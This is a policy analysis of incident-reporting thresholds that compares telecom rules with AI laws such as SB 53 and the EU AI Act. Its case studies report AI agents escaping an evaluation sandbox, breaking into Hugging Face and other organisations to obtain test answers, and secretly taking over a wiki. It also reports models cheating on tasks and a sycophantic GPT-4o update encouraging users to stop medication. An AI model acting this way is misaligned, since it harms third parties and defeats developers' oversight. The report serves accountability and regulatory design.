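British law requires telecom companies to report any "security compromise" that has a significant effect on their service, and the term includes ordinary outages. The regulator, Ofcom, gives numbers for what it considers significant in its *General statement of policy under section 105Y of the Communications Act 2003*. For fixed lines, the main thresholds are 100,000 customers for an hour, or 10,000 customers for eight hours. A small company must report an eight-hour outage that affects a quarter of its customers, even if that is fewer than 10,000.

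The British threshold is far lower if people cannot make emergency calls, at 1,000 customers for one hour. A town with 1,000 telephone lines that lost all service would therefore meet it after one hour, and would meet the FCC's threshold after 15 hours.

Ofcom also requires companies to add together repeated failures that affect the same service in the same area within four weeks. If 100,000 fixed-line customers lost service for 20 minutes a day, the company would reach Ofcom's one-hour threshold on the third day. The same failures might never be reportable under the FCC's general threshold.

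Thresholds for mobile networks have been harder to set, as they were for the FCC. Ofcom agreed separate criteria with each of the four mobile operators, based on what each company regarded as a major failure. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Draft revised general statement of policy under section 105Y* proposed common thresholds, some of them measured in cell sites instead of customers. Ofcom expected to publish a final version that autumn, according to CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026).

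Under the draft, mobile operators would have to report the loss of a single rural cell site for eight hours. ISPreview's *Ofcom Prep New UK Telecoms Security Reporting Rules for Mobile Networks* (2026) quotes Ofcom's explanation that rural outages tend to affect wider areas with little alternative coverage. For a US company with an average of 500 users per site, the same failure would come to only 240,000 user-minutes. Ofcom's proposal addresses the rural gap in the FCC's rules, but it would also produce more reports about failures that affect very few people.

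Under the draft, a company must also report an incident with a significant effect even if it falls below every threshold. This makes it harder for companies to avoid reporting by staying just under a threshold, but leaves them less certain about what the law requires.

### One outage under three sets of rules

The table below gives the main figures. The EU row shows what national authorities must pass on to ENISA under the 2021 guideline, not what companies must report.

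| Rules | Main size thresholds | Examples of other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Part 4 | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | Failure of 911 call routing, a mobile switching centre or a satellite; 667 OC3 minutes |
| EU, reports to ENISA | Over 15% of national users for over 1 hour, 10% for 2, 5% for 4, 2% for 6 or 1% for 8; or 1 million user-hours | No access to 112; an island or capital affected; an election day |
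| UK, fixed lines | 100,000 customers for 1 hour; 10,000 customers or 25% of the company's customers, whichever is fewer, for 8 hours | 1,000 customers without emergency calls for 1 hour; a possible link to loss of life; media coverage |
| UK, mobile (2026 draft) | 100,000 customers or 150 cell sites for any duration; 25 sites for 2 hours; 10,000 customers or 25% for 8 hours | One rural cell site for 8 hours; a possible link to loss of life; media coverage |

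Suppose that 200,000 fixed-line telephone users, each a separate customer, lose service for 90 minutes in a country of 10 million users. The outage totals 18 million user-minutes, which is 20 times the FCC's threshold, so the company must report it under the FCC's rules. It must also report it under Ofcom's guidance, because more than 100,000 customers have lost service for over an hour.

Under the EU guideline, the outage's size alone would not require the national authority to report it to ENISA. It affects 2 percent of users, and an outage of this length must affect more than 15 percent to qualify. It also amounts to only 300,000 user-hours. If it lasted five hours, it would reach 1 million and qualify. If it had prevented people from calling 112, it would qualify on that ground after 90 minutes.

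The American and British rules can also give different results for the same outage. If 100,000 fixed-line customers cannot make emergency calls for ten minutes, the company must report the outage in Britain, where there is no minimum duration for a failure of that size, but not in the United States, where the outage is too short.

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic combine size thresholds with a list of events that are reportable even when they affect few people. Lawmakers should do the same for AI, but such a list works only if companies can tell when a listed event has happened. A company may not notice a break-in to its systems for months, though an alarm can alert it to a failed line. Ofcom's guidance covers significant cyberattacks regardless of how many users they affect, yet Ofcom received only nine reports of cyber incidents in the year before its 2026 consultation. It was investigating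 whether that figure reflected the actual number of incidents.

For AI, the closest counterparts to these events are the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), a developer's loss of control over a model, and the failure of an AI system that an emergency service relies on. A stolen model may keep working normally for its users, so the developer would need security monitoring to discover the theft.

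## What AI laws make reportable, tested on the Hugging Face incident

California's law counts model theft and loss of control as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or injury, so a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft to the state until it harmed someone.

### The American state laws

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

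- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

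A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

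Under these conditions, a developer may have to report a less harmful incident but not a more harmful one. If a model escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital's computers, and one patient is injured, the developer must report it. If a criminal directs the model through the same attack step by step and 60 patients die, the incident seems to fall outside the definition, because a human supervised the model and no listed type of weapon was involved. The developer might have to report it only if getting past the model's safeguards counts as evading the developer's control.

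Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. It sensibly excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", because otherwise a developer that tested its models for deception would have more to report than one that did not.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define the term exactly as California's law does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Any weakness in California's definition therefore exists in all three states. New York's law differs in scope. It exempts academic institutions and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state (Morrison Foerster).

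### The European definitions

The EU's definition of a serious incident sets a much lower bar. Under the wording that applies to the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
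- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, and so is a breach of rights that injures nobody. But some harm must still have happened.

Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*). The draft narrows the rights category to significant interference on a large scale (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025). On that reading, a hiring tool that unlawfully rejected one applicant would not qualify, though it might if it rejected thousands.

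The European Commission's (2025) draft expressly excludes general-purpose models. Two other texts cover those models, and both are broader than the Act itself. The Commission's separate, non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice also makes serious cybersecurity breaches a separate category, alongside deaths and damage to infrastructure. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists cyberattacks and the theft of model weights as examples. A developer that has signed the code would therefore have to report stolen weights to the AI Office even if the theft had injured nobody.

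The code also covers some near misses, but only after a serious incident has happened. The report on that incident must describe any related patterns the developer has noticed, which can include near misses.

### What happened at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

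OpenAI had been measuring how well these models could hack. For the test, its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. As far as is publicly known, no human told them to. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited and report no physical injury.

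Other developers soon disclosed similar events. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed passwords or other credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

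### Why California did not require a report

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the four clauses clearly did not apply. The agents may well have been out of OpenAI's control, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

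It is less clear whether the deception clause made the incident reportable. Arnold and Llerena break the clause into three conditions and doubt that the incident met all of them. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public shows that they tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

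The remaining condition is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. The case that the incident meets it is stronger than they allow, because an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But the law sets no baseline for measuring an increase, so a company's lawyers could defend either answer.

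Google's incident would be even harder to bring under this clause. A model that breaks into a company because it mistakes the company for part of the test has not deceived anyone, even though the company suffers the same intrusion.

The models' unreleased status does not seem to have been the obstacle to reporting. SB 53 requires reports to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the legislature evidently expected some incidents to happen before release.

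### Why the answer in Europe is uncertain

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Lawyers and politicians disagree about which kinds of model and harm the Act covers.

The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

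The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. No court has settled the point, but this is the better reading for a reporting rule because developers may test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

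It is just as unclear whether the attack caused the kind of harm the Act covers. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition. It is reportable if one accepts the Commission's guidelines, or the code of practice that OpenAI has signed, because both cover cybersecurity breaches.

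Whether an incident must be reported therefore depends on facts that could easily be different next time. A developer that had not signed the code could argue that it must report only the Act's four kinds of harm. Even the code might not apply if a model escaped and spent weeks on the open internet without breaching anyone's security.

In September OpenAI confirmed a similar case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and exchanged messages there for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI filed an incident report anyway, but The Next Web pointed out that no category in the code clearly fits such a case.

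OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. In early December it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January. According to The Next Web, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could close a case on that ground without deciding what developers have to report.

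### Potential effect and actual injury

The FCC's triggers depend on potential effect, so a large enough failure is reportable even if nobody tried to make a call. Most of the American AI definition instead requires actual harm. A telephone rule on that model would require a report on a failed switch only if someone died or was injured as a result. The regulator would then receive reports mainly of disasters that were already in the news. Arnold and Llerena make the same criticism of the state laws.

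However, lawmakers could not copy the FCC's formula. A telephone company can determine the potential effect of a switch failure within minutes by looking up how many working numbers the switch serves, but an AI developer has no comparable way to find out how many people an escaped model might have hurt. The deception clause's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is meant to capture potential effect, but the clause gives no unit for measuring that risk.

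The FCC's equipment triggers, which apply regardless of the number of users, are easier to adapt. Lawmakers could make the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable in the same way by deleting the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from California's clause.

Similarly, the World Health Organization's regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

### A test on ten incidents

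*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests whether criteria of this kind catch the incidents they should. It collects 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and reduces them to eight. An assessor works through these in order, starting with whether AI helped cause the event. The assessor escalates immediately if the AI helped with a weapon of mass destruction, if its weights were stolen or if its developer lost control of it, whatever harm has followed. For other events, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, then considers how severe the harm is, whether it has spread across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. The final criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

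The possible results were "escalate" (for events that need international coordination), "alert" (for events other countries should know about) and "discard". The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. For each, they recorded which step decided the result and what evidence was available at the time, then varied details of the case to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
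|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental health problems | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
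| An AI agent platform, Moltbook, left its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later committed a school shooting | Discard |

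The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role. The espionage campaign led to immediate escalation. The Moltbook exposure had done little actual harm, but it triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion.

The criteria were harder to apply to the cases of sexualised images and mental health. Each image or conversation fell below the severity threshold, so the criteria covered these harms only when the assessors grouped many of them together. Even then, neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm, according to the scale's numerical descriptions. Both were escalated anyway, which suggests that the decision rested partly on the assessors' judgement.

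Gomez and colleagues then compared these findings with the laws' wording. They concluded that California and the EU mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, and that a developer is badly placed to confirm it. The developer may see a model give dangerous help or discover that the model's weights have left its systems, but any injury happens outside those systems. The people who could see the injury usually do not know about the event that led to it.

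They also found a gap between the ways the two laws set thresholds. One law's test, "serious harm to a person's health", is too vague for a developer to check against its own data. California's figures are clear but so high that a breach that psychologically harmed some of 10,000 users would not meet them. An EU law on financial companies' computer failures takes a middle course, with tests such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours' disruption.

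The study cannot show how often current laws miss serious incidents. Ten cases are too few, and the researchers who designed the criteria also applied them, with no independent list of events that deserved escalation. They also did not test all ten cases against the laws. The criticism of the laws is still persuasive because it depends on the text of the statutes, which anyone can check, and the Hugging Face incident followed a few months later.

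### Near misses, volume and vague words

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommends that governments require reports on near misses and on incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent breakouts from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into and the developers' own announcements. None of these sources is dependable, because a developer may stay silent and a victim may never find out that the intruder was an AI agent.

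One objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, an agency with a small staff could easily overlook the next incident like Hugging Face's among thousands of trivial cases. Most hospital safety events are also minor. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, an online summary of a 2025 paper, reports that 82 percent injure nobody and fewer than 1 percent cause serious injury. The FCC also received too many reports under its trigger for failed circuits.

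Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden by letting companies report less urgent events periodically. They would select events by how much a report would add to the government's understanding of risk. Unexpected events would qualify, as would events that revealed advanced hacking ability or a security failure. This is a good principle for a regulator, but it would work poorly as a trigger for company reports because two companies could disagree in good faith about what is unexpected.

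The same paper criticises existing laws for relying on "loss of control" and "deception", which are hard to define and often impossible to establish without an investigation. A company should not have to finish an investigation to know whether to file a report.

A trigger based on something engineers can observe would help with both volume and vagueness. The law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system. This rule would have covered the breaches at Hugging Face and those that Anthropic and Google disclosed, without anyone having to establish what the model intended. It would exclude cheating that stays inside a test. But it would work only if developers noticed the access, and outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the activity on the German wiki.

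### Attempts to widen California's law

OpenAI, which originally opposed SB 53, proposed something similar in August 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define such incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

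The word "could" would make an event reportable before anyone knew what harm had followed, as the FCC's count of potentially affected users does for outages. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have qualified. But the proposed definition covers only what a model does to outsiders, so the theft of a model's weights would apparently still be reportable only after an injury. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around their developer's internal security controls.

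Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Wiener's original bill, SB 1047. Newsom later signed SB 53, which is narrower.

The states' definition was still narrow at the end of November, and Fischer and Presta wrote then that no breakout had clearly met it. They also found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a breakout. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord committing them to controls and audits. The Illinois and New York laws take effect at the start of 2027.

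SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must comply. This review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". The FCC has been able to revise its triggers by changing its own rules, as it did in 2004 and 2016. Arnold and Llerena want legislatures to give AI regulators a limited version of this power.

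## Whether AI harm can be counted as outages are

The telecom formula, which counts potential effect instead of actual harm, is easy to adapt to AI. A regulator could require a report when the number of users a faulty system potentially affects, multiplied by the fault's duration in minutes, reaches 900,000.

### An AI version of user-minutes

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and a fault in its model potentially affects them all, just as a failed switch potentially affects every telephone number it serves. The fault would reach the FCC's threshold of 900,000 user-minutes in 0.045 seconds, so the 30-minute minimum would be the only condition that mattered. Any fault that lasted half an hour would be reportable, whether it produced dangerous medical advice or too many exclamation marks.

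The table works through three invented cases.

| Illustration | Users | Duration | User-minutes | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault that affects every user | 1.2 billion | 30 minutes | 36 billion | 40,000 |
| An update that goes wrong for 0.01 percent of users | 120,000 | 1 week | 1.2 billion | 1,344 |
| A fault that affects ten users, three of whom die | 10 | 1 week | 100,800 | 0.11 |

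The fault in the last row would have to continue for 62.5 days to become reportable. By this measure, a week of bad restaurant recommendations for 120,000 people is 12,000 times as serious as three deaths. Counting only the minutes people spend using the chatbot would reduce the totals but not change the ratio if both groups used it equally.

A higher threshold would not help. With a threshold of 36 billion user-minutes, the update in the second row could run for almost 30 weeks before anyone had to report it. Percentage thresholds like those in the EU's telecom guideline have the same weakness, because even 1 percent of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people.

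### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication.

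Few harmful AI events resemble an outage as closely as OpenAI's sycophantic model update did. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, to a good outage postmortem in a blog post of the same name.

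ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update potentially affected all of them for four days, the total was about 2.9 trillion user-minutes, or 3.2 million times the FCC's threshold. But an update that made every reply slightly more formal would have scored the same. The figure reflects the size of ChatGPT's audience, not how many people took bad advice, which OpenAI did not estimate.

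OpenAI also had no measurement that could have triggered a report. Its tests before release generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Engineers' readings get worse when a telecom switch fails, whereas here an important reading, users' approval, looked healthy, perhaps because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

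Dai and colleagues explain that OpenAI noticed the problem because so many people posted about it on Twitter. They contrast this with Reddit posts from around the same time about severe mental health crises, in which people seemed to have developed "spiritual delusions" through ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully account for them, and OpenAI could not end them by restoring an earlier version. Posts about them were also less shareable than screenshots of absurd flattery, which Dai and colleagues suspect is part of why the company responded less decisively.

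### What user-minutes require and AI harm lacks

The Reddit cases had no clear start or end. A delusion may build up over hundreds of messages, none alarming on its own, and OpenAI has acknowledged that recognising risk that emerges only over time is a difficult, long-term problem. Even the GPT-4o update could be said to have ended when OpenAI changed the instructions on Sunday, when it completed the rollback, or when the last user who had stopped taking medication started again. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean when the provider fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

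Nor is there an agreed normal level. Telephone companies expect calls to go through, so a large number of failures is plainly abnormal. But some of a chatbot's users will be in distress however well it works. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week:

- about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent
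- about 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

Some people fall into more than one group. Gomez and colleagues put the first group at around 500,000 people, or about 5 billion user-minutes a week, so OpenAI would have to file a report every week indefinitely. But these figures count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI did not estimate how many of its users would be in the same state without ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether 0.07 percent is high, low or ordinary.

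Because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how OpenAI detects them can also change its estimates substantially. Suppose a detector checks a million users, 700 of whom show signs of psychosis or mania. It finds 630 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, or 999 people, so most of the people it flags are false positives. If a new version wrongly flags two in every 1,000, the number of people flagged rises by 61 percent even though nobody's condition has changed. OpenAI warns that its tools will keep changing and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones.

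Much of the harm appears outside the provider's systems. A telecom network records blocked calls, but a chat log doesn't show that a user was later hospitalized or that a marriage broke down. Sidhu and colleagues write that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects unless the people affected report them. Automated monitoring also misses many faults within the provider's own service. They cite an analysis in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, see even less.

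AI harm also usually has more than one cause. A cut cable is enough to explain why a call failed, but a user who becomes delusional may already have been ill, may have sought out the chatbot because of the illness, and may have had friends or websites encouraging the same beliefs. Gomez and colleagues found that they could not tell, for any single conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Researchers might be able to answer the question for a large group by comparing users with similar people who do not use chatbots, but that would take months or years, which is too long for a reporting deadline.

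Severity varies from person to person. The same reply may amuse one user and reinforce another's psychosis. Some developers already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but Gomez and colleagues note that these predictions are not used to assess how severe an incident was.

### Biased decisions

Biased decisions raise most of these problems at once. Suppose a lender's AI system rejects 20 percent of qualified mortgage applicants from one group and 30 percent from another. Out of 1,000 qualified applicants from the second group, it rejects 300 instead of 200. The bias kept 100 people from getting a mortgage, but nobody can say which 100, because all 300 received the same kind of letter.

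User-minutes cannot measure the harm of an unfair rejection, because a rejection has no obvious duration. It takes a second to issue and may affect where a family lives for 20 years. A single applicant also cannot see that anything is wrong. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) write in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that individuals bear the harm of unfair treatment, but the law and most researchers define fairness in terms of groups.

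In one respect, though, bias is easier to measure than psychological harm. The lender has a record of every applicant and every decision, so if it also knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can calculate the two rejection rates itself. But it has no agreed figure for how large a gap should be reportable.

### Telecom also relies on estimates

Supporters of the formula can reply that telecom regulators do not measure harm either. The FCC counts people who might have made a call, whether or not they tried, and it uses averages for mobile networks. If such rough figures are good enough for regulating telephones, AI regulators should not wait for an exact count of the people a chatbot has harmed.

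This is right about precision, and financial regulators have taken the same view. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies to report major computer failures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the detailed criteria, requires a company that cannot count the affected clients to estimate the number from comparable periods. It also settles an unclear start time by convention, counting from the moment of detection, or from the first trace in the company's logs if the company later finds one.

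But the telecom estimates are uncertain only about how many people were affected, since everyone served by a failed switch loses the same service. The users of a sycophantic chatbot are easy to count, but it is hard to know how the chatbot affected them.

Estimates therefore suit AI best when the provider can specify the fault. OpenAI could work out who received replies from the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, and an employer could list the applicants whom a hiring tool scored while it contained a known error. A provider can also count bad replies instead of harmed users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that recent changes had cut the share of replies falling short of its own standards by 65 to 80 percent across several kinds of sensitive conversation. This is closer to what the FCC counts, since it measures how often the service fails. But a bad reply is harder to identify than a dead line,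 and clinicians who judged such replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Developers should include the number of people exposed to a specified fault in any incident report. But that number cannot be the only trigger for reporting, because an annoying fault and a deadly one can expose the same number of people.

### Severity levels and grouping

The simplest fix is to sort harms by severity and set a separate threshold for each level. A law might require a report for a single death to which an AI system plausibly contributed, for ten hospital admissions, and for lesser distress only when it became more common. Such a law would require a report of the three deaths among ten users, which the user-minute formula missed.

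Counting works less well for diffuse harm. In the test by Gomez and colleagues, the sexualised images made with Grok and the psychological harm from chatbots fell below the threshold because the severity scale had no rule for adding up moderate harm in several categories. Such a rule would have to state how much distress is equivalent to a given loss of dignity. Gomez and colleagues accept that any severity scale involves value judgements and tends to give more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage.

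Some rules count repeated small incidents together. Under DORA's detailed rules, a financial company must treat several minor incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Companies must check for such groups every month, though the smallest are exempt. The European Union's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) requires them to report the group in aggregated form. The European Union's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) contains a similar rule in general cybersecurity law, but the incidents must together meet a threshold for financial loss.

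Suppose a software error blocks payments for 30,000 of a bank's customers in January, another 40,000 in March and another 35,000 in May. No single failure reaches DORA's threshold of more than 100,000 clients, but together they affect 105,000. To count as major, an incident normally has to affect a critical service and meet two thresholds. Repeated complaints from different customers would meet the second, and the bank would have to report the three failures as one major incident.

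An AI law could use this rule for some kinds of diffuse harm. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images of people an hour, all from one feature that lacked a safeguard. Thousands of unlawful rejections by one hiring tool would also form a natural group. The AI Act already has a similar concept, the "widespread infringement". One form of it, as quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance, is a breach that harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once.

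Conversations that worsen a mental illness are harder to group because their common root cause is unclear. If the model counts as the cause, every bad conversation belongs to one incident that lasts as long as the product does. If the cause must be more specific, such as a change in training, the company may not know which conversations belong together until it has finished investigating. Grouping also requires a record of each event. A bank logs every failed payment, but most harmful conversations are never recorded as harmful.

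### Reporting rates instead of events

Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions" because they continue at a low level across a large population. If the law treats a standing condition as an incident, it is always reportable, and the reports soon stop being informative. If it doesn't, the regulator never learns of the harm. They recommend adopting the approach banks take to fraud. Banks accept that some fraud will always occur, track their losses against a normal level, and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer would report when a harm became unusually frequent or severe, or began to affect different people.

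EU law already requires something like this of medical device manufacturers. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) lets a manufacturer agree with regulators to send periodic summaries of similar serious incidents instead of separate reports, for example once it has found the root cause. The manufacturer must also report any statistically significant increase in minor incidents or expected side effects that could upset the balance between a device's benefits and risks. It has to document the frequency it expects, and its monitoring plan must set out the statistical method and observation period. Because these terms are already documented, the manufacturer cannot easily switch to a more favorable comparison after the numbers rise.

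A chatbot developer could do the same by stating, before release, how often it expected the model to affirm a delusion or encourage self-harm, and how it would measure this. Such a rule would have caught the GPT-4o update only if it had covered sycophancy, which OpenAI was not yet measuring before releases in April 2025. The company added sycophancy to its pre-release checks afterwards, and in October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. A regulator could keep a minimum list of behaviors for all developers to measure and extend it after each unexpected problem, instead of leaving each company to discover these problems separately.

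Developers would also need common definitions. OpenAI has published rates of possible psychosis, mania and suicidal intent. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for "disempowerment potential" and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, with the rate rising between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues point out that these categories overlap but don't match, so nobody can compare or combine the figures. Both sets of figures also come from one-off studies, whereas a tolerance needs continuous data.

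Rate reports reveal only changes, so a harm present since a product's launch becomes part of its normal level. Better data would not fix this. If each company sets its own normal level, the company with the worst record can cause the most harm before it has to report. The law would also need an absolute ceiling, at least for the most serious harms.

### What a statistical alarm can catch

A rate that goes up may have done so by chance, so a reporting rule has to specify how large a rise counts. Factories face the same question when they count defects, and Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) gives a standard answer. If events happen independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count (its typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

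limit = average + 3 × √average

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 normally shows a certain harm, and a developer checks a random sample of a million conversations every week. The developer expects 10 cases a week. The square root of 10 is about 3.16, and adding three times that to 10 gives a limit of about 19.5, so 20 cases set off the alarm. If the true rate doubles, the average rises to 20, and the alarm will go off in only about half of the weeks.

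| Conversations in the sample | Cases expected | Limit | Chance that one sample reveals a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 percent |
| 1 million | 10 | 19.5 | 53 percent |
| 10 million | 100 | 130 | Over 99.9 percent |

A sample of 100,000 conversations is almost useless for counting AI harm, although it would sound large in a company's report. Even a sample of 10 million, which a small developer might not have, would reveal a 20 percent rise in harm only about one time in six.

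Repeated sampling makes a rise in the rate of harm easier to detect if the rise lasts. Ontario Tech University's *Statistical quality control tipsheet* defines the average run length as the expected number of samples before one crosses the limit, which is 1 divided by the chance that any single sample does. With a million conversations sampled each week, the alarm would take about two weeks on average to detect a doubled rate, and it would go off by mistake about once in 290 weeks. With 100,000 a week, detection would take about 19 weeks. The GPT-4o update was in full use for about three days before the rollback began, so weekly sampling could easily have missed it, though daily sampling of many more conversations might have caught it.

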